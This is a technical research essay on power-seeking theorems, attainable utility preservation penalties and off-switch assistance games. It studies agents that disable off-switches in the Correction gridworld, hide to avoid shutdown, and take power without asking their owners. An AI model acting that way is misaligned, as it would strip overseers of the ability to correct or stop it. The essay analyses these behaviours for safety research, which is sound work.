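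### Gains that cost some goals something

These dissenting goals show one way a gain in power can divide an auxiliary set, which is by closing off something that a particular goal needs. A factory robot that sells the press and buys ten other machines can serve many more production goals, but V* falls to zero for the goal of keeping the press in working order, unless the robot can buy the press back. If the robot kept the press and got the ten machines for free, no goal in the set would be worse off.

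Delay can also make the action that leads to more POWER the worse choice. Turner and colleagues warn against assuming that optimal agents seek POWER by definition, and they give a counterexample that Turner repeats in his dissertation. An agent can settle in one of three places. One action puts all three within reach, while the other takes the agent more directly to two of them. With random rewards and a discount factor approaching 1, the first action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. Yet the first action is best for only a third of the goals, those that give the most reward in the extra place. For the other two thirds, it delays the agent's arrival at the best place. POWER is an average, so a large gain for a minority of goals can outweigh a small loss for the majority.

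A teleporter makes the effect of delay easier to see. Suppose a robot in a hall has ten possible goals, each of which gives 1 point per step spent in a different room. Nine of the rooms are three steps away on foot, and the tenth has no door. A teleporter five steps away can put the robot in any room one step later. With γ at 0.9, a robot at the teleporter has a V* of 9 for every goal. From the hall, walking to one of the nine rooms is worth 7.29, while going there by teleporter is worth 5.31. All ten goals therefore have a higher V* at the teleporter than in the hall, but the trip to the teleporter is worthwhile only for the goal that rewards being in the tenth room.

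So goals can agree that a powerful position is worth having but disagree about whether to seek it. They can even agree not to seek it. If all ten rooms had doors, every goal would favor walking. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Advanced technology and hoarded resources might be useful in general, but acquiring them would delay the delivery.

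The argument from the maximum also covers goals that reward shutdown itself. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for every step it spends switched off, and it can switch itself off in time for the next step. Its V* for this goal is 9. If the robot gains new tools, V* stays at 9 because it can still shut down. V* falls only if gaining the tools disables the switch or delays the shutdown. Resisting shutdown therefore doesn't serve this goal as it does the others, but a larger budget may leave its V* unchanged.

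Goals about human control work similarly if the agent can return the control it takes. Suppose a goal gives 1 point for each step in which the factory's owner can stop the robot. V* is 10 while the owner has that ability. If the robot takes control but can return it by the next step, V* in the new state is 9, whether or not the robot intends to return it. If the owner can never regain control, V* is 0. A goal could also require that the owner has never lost control. One brief takeover would then permanently reduce its V* to 0, while V* for making widgets might go up.

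Only some gains in power bring such goals into conflict with the rest. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anything another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Power comes at least partly at others' expense when people want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is natural to treat such an aversion as just as likely as an attraction. A designer who wants the auxiliary set to represent objections to power has to include them deliberately, since random sampling will not favor them.

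### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney's main negative result concerns choices between different kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the other three 1/6 each. Which position is better depends on the agent's goal.

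| Goal | Expected utility if the agent can rule out an outcome | Expected utility if the agent can boost an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose, unless we know more about how their goals arise. Permuting the outcomes does not avoid this problem, because it cannot turn a goal with three good outcomes into a goal with one.

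This objection does weaken the claim that sampled goals agree. If an auxiliary set contained both kinds of goal, moving from the first position to the second would lower V* by 1/6 for one kind and raise it by 1/6 for the other. But this disagreement arises because the move trades one ability for another. A position that offered both abilities would be good for both kinds of goal.

Sampled goals would also agree about absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility for any goal, and almost absolute power is almost as good. He concludes that we may learn little from this agreement about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out, for instance, a quiet private life. We learn more from it about agents with a real chance of near-total control. Sampled goals therefore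 agree most about gains that bring an agent close to total control, which a designer has most reason to worry about, and least about modest trade-offs.

### Random desires in one-off and repeated choices

Gallow also starts from random goals but finds less convergence. He draws the value of each possible world independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same mean. An agent with such desires that faces a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one act brings the agent a fortune and the other brings it nothing, because worlds in which the agent is rich are no more valuable on average than other worlds. With three acts to choose from, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best.

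The even split depends on there being no later choice. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and see tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and the agent has random desires, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being the best, so the agent will usually wait. The argument from the maximum applies again, because waiting is worth as much as the best remaining prize.

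Gallow avoids calling this a bias towards power or survival. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose roulette, because more possible choices follow from it. A set of random auxiliary goals might therefore be a poor indicator of some things people ordinarily call power.

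His framework also raises a difficulty for the argument from the maximum. Gallow thinks that in realistic decisions an agent can care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself. "The press works and the robot never took the key" is then a different outcome from "the press works and the robot took the key but didn't use it". Taking the key rules out the first outcome as well as adding options, so it will lower the best value attainable under some goals. If a designer samples goals that make such fine distinctions, at best a majority of them, rather than all, will favor taking the key. The random goals in the AUP gridworlds assigned rewards to states, so they could make few distinctions of this kind.

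### What the theorems leave open about real agents

Thorstad is mainly concerned with a stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems don't prove this, only that optimal agents tend to preserve options and avoid shutdown. The step from there to taking resources from everybody else is a conjecture in the 2021 paper. Gallow adds that a future without people might offer an agent fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions. Neither point affects how the attainable utilities of sampled goals move together.

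Thorstad also doubts that permuted goals tell us much about what a given agent will do. He places a small positive value on helping an old lady across the street and a large negative value on robbing her. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her, most permutations favor a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) describes a related weakness, which he calls designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose an agent's goals, although we need to know about their choices.

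Turner and colleagues partly accept this, noting that counting permutations gives each one equal weight, when designers may be far more likely to specify some than others. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though Turner and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

When a designer fills AUP's auxiliary set with random numbers, she gets permuted goals, so counting them correctly describes the set. The objection is much stronger against reading these goals as guesses at her true objective, because she didn't arrive at her values by shuffling rewards among states. The fact that most random goals favor some gain in power is therefore weak evidence that she would favor it.

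Another of Thorstad's objections directly concerns random goals. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favor going there. Either Dreamland is an easy solution to the danger, or a sophisticated agent would see that all its states are much the same. But in the second case, he argues, the number of states no longer supports the conclusion that agents will avoid shutdown.

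With independent random rewards, a Dreamland of nine states has a POWER close to 0.9 for a patient agent, compared with 2/3 for the two rooms behind the right-hand door. If each goal instead assigned one shared random reward to all nine states, Dreamland's POWER would be 0.5, the same as for a single shutdown state. The agent's real influence is the same in both cases. Agreement among random goals thus depends partly on how the designer divides the world into states, and a set of plausible value hypotheses could yield a different assessment of the same change.

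### A common currency

When Turner first proposed AUP, he suggested that the content of the auxiliary goals might hardly matter because power is useful for most of them. An agent's resources, freedom of movement and continued operation affect its ability to pursue almost any goal. The 2021 paper notes that earlier work on AUP speculated that a state's optimal value correlates strongly across reward functions. The theorems partly support this by establishing which positions tend to have more POWER, but they do not measure how strong the correlation is.

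A strong correlation would help a designer who uses the auxiliary set as a gauge. If V* for most goals falls when the robot gets stuck in a corner and rises when it gets free, measuring V* for a few goals will reveal the change about as well as measuring it for a thousand. This fits with the AUP experiments, which needed only a few. The change would probably affect the designer's true objective too, even if that objective isn't in the set.

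The same correlation means that the auxiliary goals give an agent little reason to doubt actions that increase its power. Suppose the agent treats these goals as candidates for the true objective and considers an action that would give it more power while giving up little. If V* rises for nearly all the candidates, the agent has little reason to think the action might be a mistake, and an answer from the owner would rarely change its choice. Sampling more goals of the same kind would only make the agent more confident. It would hesitate if it assigned substantial probability to goals that the action would harm, such as the goal that the owner should never lose control, but random sampling seldom produces such goals.

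## What changes when gains in ability are penalized too

AUP agents often avoid gaining power, even though a gain in power rarely makes random auxiliary goals harder to achieve. They avoid it because the formula takes the absolute value of each change in attainable utility, which penalizes every increase, even when attainable utility rises for every goal in the set. If a designer keeps the same goals but adds up the changes differently, the agent may seek power or ignore it.

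In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) treat whether to penalize gains as a separate design choice. They describe a family of penalties that compare what an agent could attain now with what it could have attained from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. The designer picks the goals, the baseline and a function that summarizes the differences. That function can count only losses or both losses and gains, and either version works with any set of goals.

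### Three scores for the same two goals

Suppose the robot in the hub of the two-room building can install an upgrade that doubles the points from both rooms, so that each goal gives 2 points per step in its room. Installing the upgrade takes one step in the hub, and the robot loses the chance if it does anything else.

If the robot stays put, Q* is 8.1 for both goals, because the robot can still enter the correct room one step later. Entering room A now raises Q* to 9 for the first goal and lowers it to 0 for the second. Installing the upgrade raises Q* to 16.2 for both.

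| | Entering room A | Installing the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Change for the goal of being in room A | +0.9 | +8.1 |
| Change for the goal of being in room B | −8.1 | +8.1 |
| Signed average | −3.6 | +8.1 |
| Decrease-only penalty | 4.05 | 0 |
| AUP penalty | 4.5 | 8.1 |

The signed average measures option value. By Proposition 3.3, an agent should maximize this kind of term while it waits for its true objective. A robot that does so stays out of room A and installs the upgrade. The decrease-only penalty averages the losses and counts gains as zero, so it discourages entering room A and has no effect on the upgrade. AUP penalizes the upgrade almost twice as heavily as entering room A, which the robot can never leave, even though the upgrade is good for both goals and being locked in the room is very bad for one of them.

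The average absolute change in the agent's ability to achieve the goals is never smaller than the size of the average change, and the two are equal unless ability rises for some goals and falls for others. AUP therefore penalizes the full average gain when an action makes some goals easier to achieve and none harder. The more widely useful a kind of power is, the more reliably the penalty discourages the agent from acquiring it.

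Suppose the robot's task is to spend time in room A, so its primary reward is the same as the first auxiliary goal. With λ at 1, its plans have the following discounted values.

| Plan | No penalty | Decrease-only penalty | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hub | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter room A at once | 9 | 4.95 | 4.5 |
| Install the upgrade, then enter room A | 16.2 | 8.91 | 0 |

The decrease-only robot installs the upgrade first, and would do so at any λ low enough for it to enter the room at all. The AUP robot goes straight to room A and would install the upgrade only if λ were below about 0.62. The robots have the same task and auxiliary goals, and differ only in that the AUP robot is also penalized for gains in ability.

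### Acting on the worst case

The absolute value has an exact interpretation in terms of uncertainty, although Turner and his co-authors motivate it differently. For any number x, −|x| is the smaller of x and −x. If Δᵢ stands for Qᵢ*(s, a) − Qᵢ*(s, no-op), it follows that

−(λ / n) · Σᵢ |Δᵢ| = min over all choices of σᵢ = ±1 of (λ / n) · Σᵢ σᵢΔᵢ

Each σᵢ can stand for a hypothesis about one ability. If σᵢ is +1, it is good for the agent to be able to pursue goal i, and if σᵢ is −1, it is bad. With n goals there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the two-room building has four. AUP scores each action by the combination that makes it look worst.

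| Hypothesis | Entering room A | Installing the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities are good to have | −3.6 | +8.1 |
| Only the ability to use room A is good | +4.5 | 0 |
| Only the ability to use room B is good | −4.5 | 0 |
| Both abilities are bad to have | +3.6 | −8.1 |
| Worst case | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

This set of hypotheses does disagree about power. The upgrade is worth 8.1 under the first hypothesis and −8.1 under the fourth.

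Adding the negation of every goal to the auxiliary set would not have produced the same disagreement. A goal that rewards the robot for staying out of room A gives no reason to object to a robot that could go in but never does. Under the hypothesis that the ability itself is bad, the owner would rather the robot were unable to use the room, whatever it intends to do there.

Disagreement among the hypotheses is not enough to make the robot hold back. If all four are equally likely and the robot maximizes the average, the term vanishes and only the task reward is left. Other probabilities don't help. If each ability is good to have with probability q, an action's expected score is 2q − 1 times its signed average. With q at 0.3, installing the upgrade scores −3.24, so the robot has a reason to leave it alone, but entering room A scores +1.44, so the robot has a reason to lock itself in. As long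 as the probabilities stay fixed, a gain and an equal loss of the same ability get opposite scores. AUP penalizes both, which requires pessimism as well as disagreement.

The decrease-only penalty is also a worst case, but over a milder set of hypotheses. Counting losses and ignoring gains means taking the smaller of x and 0, which is the worst case when each ability is either good to have or unimportant. None of these hypotheses makes an ability harmful, so the upgrade is useless at worst.

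AUP also picks the worst case separately at each step. Suppose the robot installs the upgrade and permanently removes it one step later. If both abilities are good to have throughout, the gain adds 8.1 and the later loss subtracts 7.29 after discounting, for a total of +0.81. If both are bad throughout, the total is −0.81. With λ at 1, AUP's penalty is 8.1 for the installation plus 7.29 for the removal, or 15.39, because it treats the abilities as harmful in the first step and valuable in the second.

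No single hypothesis about the designer's wishes could produce that total. Robust optimization normally keeps one worst-case reward function for the whole run, so AUP is more pessimistic than robust optimization over the same hypotheses. A designer may well be unsure whether she wants a more capable robot, but that uncertainty would not make her regret the upgrade one day and its removal the next. The interpretation still describes exactly how AUP ranks actions, but it is much less convincing as a description of anyone's uncertainty about the true reward.

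### Remaining able to correct the agent

Turner and colleagues (2019) penalize gains in ability as well as losses so that designers remain able to correct the agent. They admit this looks confusing at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at serving the correct objective. But suppose a factory agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. It can't earn its primary reward while it is off, so it has an incentive to hide. Hiding leaves it better able to pursue almost any auxiliary goal than being shut down would, so a penalty only on decreases wouldn't discourage it. Using the absolute value of the change in ability penalizes hiding heavily.

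The penalty also discourages the agent from switching itself off when nobody has asked it to, because that would be a large loss of ability. Turner and his co-authors want an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. A score that gives gains and losses opposite signs can't produce both effects, for the same reason that room A was attractive when q was 0.3.

One test of this is a gridworld called Correction. The agent earns its reward by reaching a target, but the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch by touching it. It can't reach the target without disabling the switch, so the best available outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and not finish the task.

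Correction was one of five levels in an ablation study, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. Options has the crate and Damage has the pacing human. In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and it should not put the vase back afterwards. In Interference, the agent should reach its target without blocking a pallet that is moving towards a human.

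Most of the agents in the study planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. The planning AUP variants shared the same λ of 0.67 and one set of auxiliary Q-values, learned for 30 random goals. The comparison also included a standard learning agent, a "model-free" AUP agent that learned without planning, and relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed. Relative reachability averages, over all states, how much harder the agent has made it to reach each one, so it works much like a decrease-only penalty with one auxiliary goal per state.

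| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Decrease-only AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
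| Standard agent | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The first two rows are the most informative because their agents had identical auxiliary values and differed only in how they treated gains. They did equally well on four levels, but on the fifth the decrease-only agent disabled its off-switch. Relative reachability failed there for the same reason, since avoiding shutdown doesn't make any state harder to reach. Turner and his co-authors expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it adopted AUP's absolute value and step-by-step comparison with inaction, but they did not run that version.

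Krakovna and colleagues ran part of that test in experiments with an off-switch. They measured change against what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and tried relative reachability and attainable utility, each with a decrease-only penalty and an absolute one. Both decrease-only agents disabled the switch, while both absolute ones left it alone. The researchers had tuned each penalty's weight for the best performance, so a poor choice of weight probably doesn't explain the failures. The result depended on how gains were treated for both measures, even though relative reachability used a separate goal for every state and attainable utility used reward functions.

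In these levels, shutdown ends the episode, and the agent loses all further ability at once. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues. Using the absolute value therefore does not guarantee in general that an agent will accept interruption, even in very small environments.

One drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that penalizing all differences can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does. A factory robot that repairs a broken press becomes better able to pursue every goal that involves the press, and AUP penalizes this gain just as it penalizes the gain from escaping shutdown. The designer can lower λ to make repairs worthwhile, but this also reduces the penalty for escape. Some recent work penalizes gains despite this drawback.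 *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the absolute value in a penalty that compares overseers' scores for each action with their scores for a cautious baseline.

### What would have happened otherwise

Whether something counts as a gain depends on the no-op. In Correction, an agent that does nothing gets shut down, so staying on is a gain. If doing nothing left the agent running, staying on would not be a gain. If the owner of the two-room building installs the upgrade herself, the robot isn't penalized for it, but it would be penalized for preventing the installation. AUP penalizes gaining power but not having it, because it makes a new comparison at every step. A robot that has already installed the upgrade can therefore keep it without penalty.

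The reliance on the no-op also explains why model-free AUP disabled the off-switch even though its penalty uses an absolute value. If the offer of the upgrade stays open for two steps instead of one, the robot can wait for one step and still install the upgrade in the next, so Q* for waiting is 14.58 instead of 8.1. Installing the upgrade immediately then changes Q* by only 1.62. The robot would gain as much from the upgrade as before, but the penalty is four fifths smaller because Q* assumes that the robot acts as well as possible after the first step.

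The same thing happens in Correction. Model-free AUP compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then doing whatever is best for each auxiliary goal, which usually means disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for each step the agent is on. With γ at 0.996, as in their experiments, staying on forever is worth 250 points. They calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch immediately. Under their definition of the goal, it should be 0, because the agent is also on while it waits. Either penalty is negligible compared with the 250 points the agent would lose by being shut down. Model-free AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, which is too high for the agent to finish ordinary tasks.

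The planning agents avoid this problem by extending the period of inaction. They compare acting once and then doing nothing until step nine with doing nothing the whole time. In Correction, the agent is still on at the end of the first sequence and switched off at the end of the second, so the penalty is large. A two-step comparison is enough for the upgrade with the two-step offer, because V* in the hub is 18 if the robot installs the upgrade and then waits, and 9 if it waits twice and lets the offer lapse.

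As Krakovna and colleagues observe, the longer comparison misses any effects that come after the single step at which it compares the two sequences. If a shutdown were due in 20 steps, an agent that compared the sequences nine steps ahead would be switched on in both, so it could disable the switch with little penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore sum the differences over all future steps, giving later ones less weight.

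The designer also has to decide when the inaction baseline begins. Using the starting state as the baseline instead penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. With this baseline, the AUP agent went out of its way to stop the pallet in Interference. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in a level where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry human. Agents that tried to preserve their starting abilities took the sushi off the belt.

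Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this but creates an incentive for the agent to undo its own work, which the absolute value can strengthen. In Offset, the vase would have broken without the agent. Once the agent has rescued it, the world differs from the baseline and the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, every agent that combined this baseline with an absolute penalty did so. One kind of decrease-only agent did not, because it considered only whether states were reachable, not how long they took to reach, so rescuing the vase brought no penalty.

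AUP's step-by-step comparison avoids this, because the agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and would be penalized again for putting the vase back. The robot that installed and then removed its upgrade was penalized twice for the same reason. Choosing the worst case again at each step makes little sense as a belief about the designer, but it gives the agent no incentive to undo its own good work.

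The two research groups got different results when they tested the starting-state baseline with an off-switch. Turner and his co-authors found that the AUP agent with this baseline disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found that all the agents with this baseline left it alone, and they suggest this is probably because disabling it is irreversible. The implementations differed in several ways, including how the researchers set the weight of the penalty, and neither group identified which difference was responsible.

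Even the step-by-step comparison depends on inaction being a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Because AUP takes the absolute value of the change in ability, it would also penalize the agent for steering round a bend, which leaves it far more able than crashing would. A better default would be to keep following the road, but as Krakovna and colleagues say, such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

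### The version without the absolute value

In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues tested a version of AUP without the absolute value. It behaved just like ordinary AUP, which seems to contradict all this.

This is partly because the test covered only Options and Damage, and neither level has an off-switch to disable. Decrease-only AUP had already passed both in the 2019 study, so these levels are poor tests of whether penalizing gains matters.

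The formula printed in the paper's appendix is harder to explain. It subtracts the signed change from the task reward:

R(s, a) − (λ / n) · Σᵢ [ Qᵢ*(s, a) − Qᵢ*(s, no-op) ]

This reward falls when the agent gains ability and rises when it loses ability. In the two-room building with λ at 1, the robot would be penalized 8.1 for installing the upgrade and receive a bonus of 3.6 for locking itself in room A. In Options, the agent should receive a bonus for pushing the crate into the corner, which an ordinary AUP agent avoids doing.

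The bonus looks large enough to matter. In Options, the AUP agent scored about 15 points more than the plain agent on average across random goals, which is roughly how much ability an agent loses when the crate gets stuck. With λ at 0.01, as in the experiment, the bonus for that loss would be around 0.15. The task could give at most 0.08 in a 20-step episode, because the researchers had scaled its reward down to 0.004 per step.

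The minus sign could be a misprint. If the code added the signed change, losses would reduce the agent's reward, and it would be unsurprising for the agent to avoid the same side effects as ordinary AUP. However, Turner and his co-authors call the formula a power penalty and say it penalizes changes in the agent's average optimal value, which fits the minus sign better. The printed formula could also be correct, and something else about the levels or the training could have kept the agent away from the crate.

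Running both versions in Correction with planning would help settle the matter, but the appendix reports no such test. An agent that subtracts the signed change should leave the off-switch alone, because staying on would be a gain, while an agent that adds it should disable the switch.

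## Whether the agent has a reason to ask before gaining power

An agent may avoid gaining power because it would be penalized, or because it doesn't know whether its owner would approve. Only the uncertainty gives it a reason to ask. The penalty in attainable utility preservation (AUP) makes the agent hold back, but whether it has a reason to ask first depends on what it would do with the answer.

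### What an answer is worth

Suppose the factory robot could take over the company's purchasing account. This would be worth 10 to the owner if she finds it acceptable and −30 if she doesn't. The robot assigns a 20% probability to her finding it unacceptable. Leaving the account alone is worth 0.

Taking the account at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the robot asks first and follows the answer, it gets 10 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, which is worth 8, or 6 more than taking the account at once.

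More generally, suppose a gain in power does harm y with probability q and otherwise brings a benefit x. Asking first is worth (1 − q)x. Without an answer, the robot can get (1 − q)x − qy by taking the power or 0 by leaving it, whichever is larger. The difference is

value of the answer = min( qy, (1 − q)x )

Asking avoids the expected harm qy if the robot would otherwise have taken the power, and gains the expected benefit (1 − q)x if it would otherwise have held back.

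| Chance that the gain is harmful | Best choice without asking | Its worth | Worth of asking first | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | take the account | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | take the account | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | take the account | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 25% | either | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | leave it | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | leave it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The answer is worth most at 25%, where taking the account and leaving it are equally good. It is worth nothing if the gain is acceptable under every hypothesis.

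The formula is a simple case of a result in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The robot tries to maximize the human's utility but doesn't know how much utility the action would bring her. If she is rational, she allows good actions and stops bad ones. The robot's incentive to propose is then the smaller of the expected benefit from cases where the action is good and the expected harm from cases where it is bad. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks both cases are possible.

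The result depends on the robot learning something about the action from the human's decision. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event, it would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

### Three robots and an upgrade

Whether a robot asks before gaining power depends on what it maximizes and which hypotheses it considers. Three robots illustrate this in the two-room building, where an upgrade doubles the points from both rooms.

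The averaging robot treats its auxiliary goals as equally likely candidates for the true objective and maximizes expected reward. It should install the upgrade whichever room is the right one, so it has no reason to ask about the upgrade, but it does have a reason to ask about the rooms. With the upgrade, it can expect a reward of 8.1 if it has to guess the room and 16.2 if it knows. Without the upgrade, these figures would be 4.5 and 9. The upgrade therefore raises the value of an answer about the rooms from 4.5 to 8.1. This robot would take the power without asking and then ask which room to go to, and its questions could be mistaken for caution.

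The AUP robot maximizes a fixed reward, so it gains nothing from asking the owner about her values. With λ at 1, going straight to room A is worth 4.5 and installing the upgrade first is worth 0. If the owner said she wanted the robot to have the upgrade, neither number would change and the robot would still not install it. With λ at 0.5, installing the upgrade first is worth 8.1 and going straight to room A is worth 6.75, so the robot would install it even if she objected.

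The AUP robot could still benefit from learning facts about the world, such as whether a door is locked. *The Veto Variable* makes the related point that oversight can be useful even to an agent that is certain of its goal, if the agent doubts its own competence. But the formula could penalize the AUP robot for asking permission, because if the owner responded by handing over the upgrade, the robot's attainable utility would rise compared with doing nothing. The designers can still correct the task reward, as Turner and colleagues assume they will, but the formula doesn't reward the agent for seeking corrections.

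The doubtful robot also maximizes expected reward, but it considers the hypothesis that its gains in ability are harmful whatever it does with them. If it gives this hypothesis a probability of 20% in the purchasing example, it should hold back and ask. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, it should wait for up to 13 steps, since 8 points after 13 steps are worth slightly more than 2 points now. It holds back only because it expects an answer, and would take the account if the owner could never reply. If the probability were above 25%, it would leave the account alone even if it expected no answer.

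Watching the owner may not be enough for the agent to learn what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* analyzes an assistant that infers a person's goal from her actions. If every action that is best for her true goal is also best for a rival goal, the assistant can't become certain of the true goal by seeing her take one of them, however rational she is. The factory owner might buy the same machines whether or not she objected to a robot buying them for her. Asking her directly would distinguish the two cases.

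A designer could also give an AUP robot a reason to ask by making it uncertain about λ. Suppose the robot thinks λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on how much the owner minds changes in the robot's abilities. Installing the upgrade first is then worth 8.1 on average, and going straight to room A is worth 6.75. If the robot could learn the right λ before choosing, it would expect 10.35, the average of 16.2 and 4.5. Asking is therefore worth 2.25 more than installing the upgrade without asking, even though the penalty formula is unchanged.

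In the delayed specification game of Turner and colleagues, the robot can't learn the true reward sooner by asking. If the reward has a 5% chance of being revealed at each step, the robot's best option in the original two-room building is to guess a room, which is worth 4.5. If it could ask and get an answer one step later, it could expect 8.1.

### When the asking stops

If asking takes up 1 point's worth of the owner's time, even the doubtful robot has a reason to ask only when the answer is worth more than 1 point. In the purchasing example, this is when the chance of harm is between 3.3% and 90%. Below this range, the robot takes the account without asking. If the possible harm were 3,000 points instead of 30, it would keep asking until the chance fell below about 0.03%.

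The robot may stop asking after a single answer. Suppose the owner always approves acceptable gains in power but also mistakenly approves one in ten harmful gains. After one yes, the chance of harm falls from 20% to 2.4%. Asking again would be worth at most 0.73, which is too little to justify asking. If the robot thinks the same answer applies to every account in the company, it will take the others without asking. To make it ask about each account, a designer has to give it separate hypotheses about each.

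*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell that also shows the effect of confidence. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It thinks her utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average and proposing the booking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and proposing it 40.5. If asking reduced the value of proposing by more than 0.5, this more confident assistant would book without her approval.

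Some of this is desirable. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. Such a robot probably wouldn't do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. They suggest that an assistant that asks only when really uncertain may be better, as long as its confidence is justified.

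Answers are also less useful if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose the robot puts the chance of harm at 2% and thinks she answers wrongly one time in ten. If she says no, its estimate rises to only about 16%. Taking the account is still worth 3.8 on average, so the robot would take it after either answer and has no reason to ask. A robot that started at 20% would raise its estimate to 69% after a no and would leave the account alone.

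Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that ignoring a person can sometimes be right. For example, a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well the car is doing it. They find that a robot defers only if it is both uncertain what a person wants and confident that her decisions reflect it. But a robot made as uncertain as possible would often fail to choose useful actions to propose.

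A robot may also know something that the owner doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has to delete files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code is for.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
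| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always lets the human decide, she should allow the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and lets her decide about new code, for an average payoff of 1.75. So under the best policy the assistant sometimes acts without approval, even though both want the same outcome and the human is rational.

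Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. If gaining power also gives an agent cameras and access to records, the agent could learn more of what the human knows and so have less reason to ask before gaining more power.

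Finally, some agents may not want an answer even if it is free. The theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may reasonably refuse information that could mislead it. This matters for AUP because the absolute value in its penalty amounts to acting on the worst case. Such pessimism can keep an agent from taking power, but it doesn't reliably make the agent want to learn whether it is allowed to take it.

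### Errors that remove the question

In the cases so far, the robot's beliefs were reasonable even when it stopped asking. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if programmers get those beliefs wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is always worth 1. Only the human knows which value is right. There is also a 10% chance that the robot has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. With this error, the robot prefers the risky action whatever the human says, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and the risky action is worth −50. These cases subtract 2.5 from the human's expected value, and she can never get more than 2, so she expects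 a loss whatever she does.

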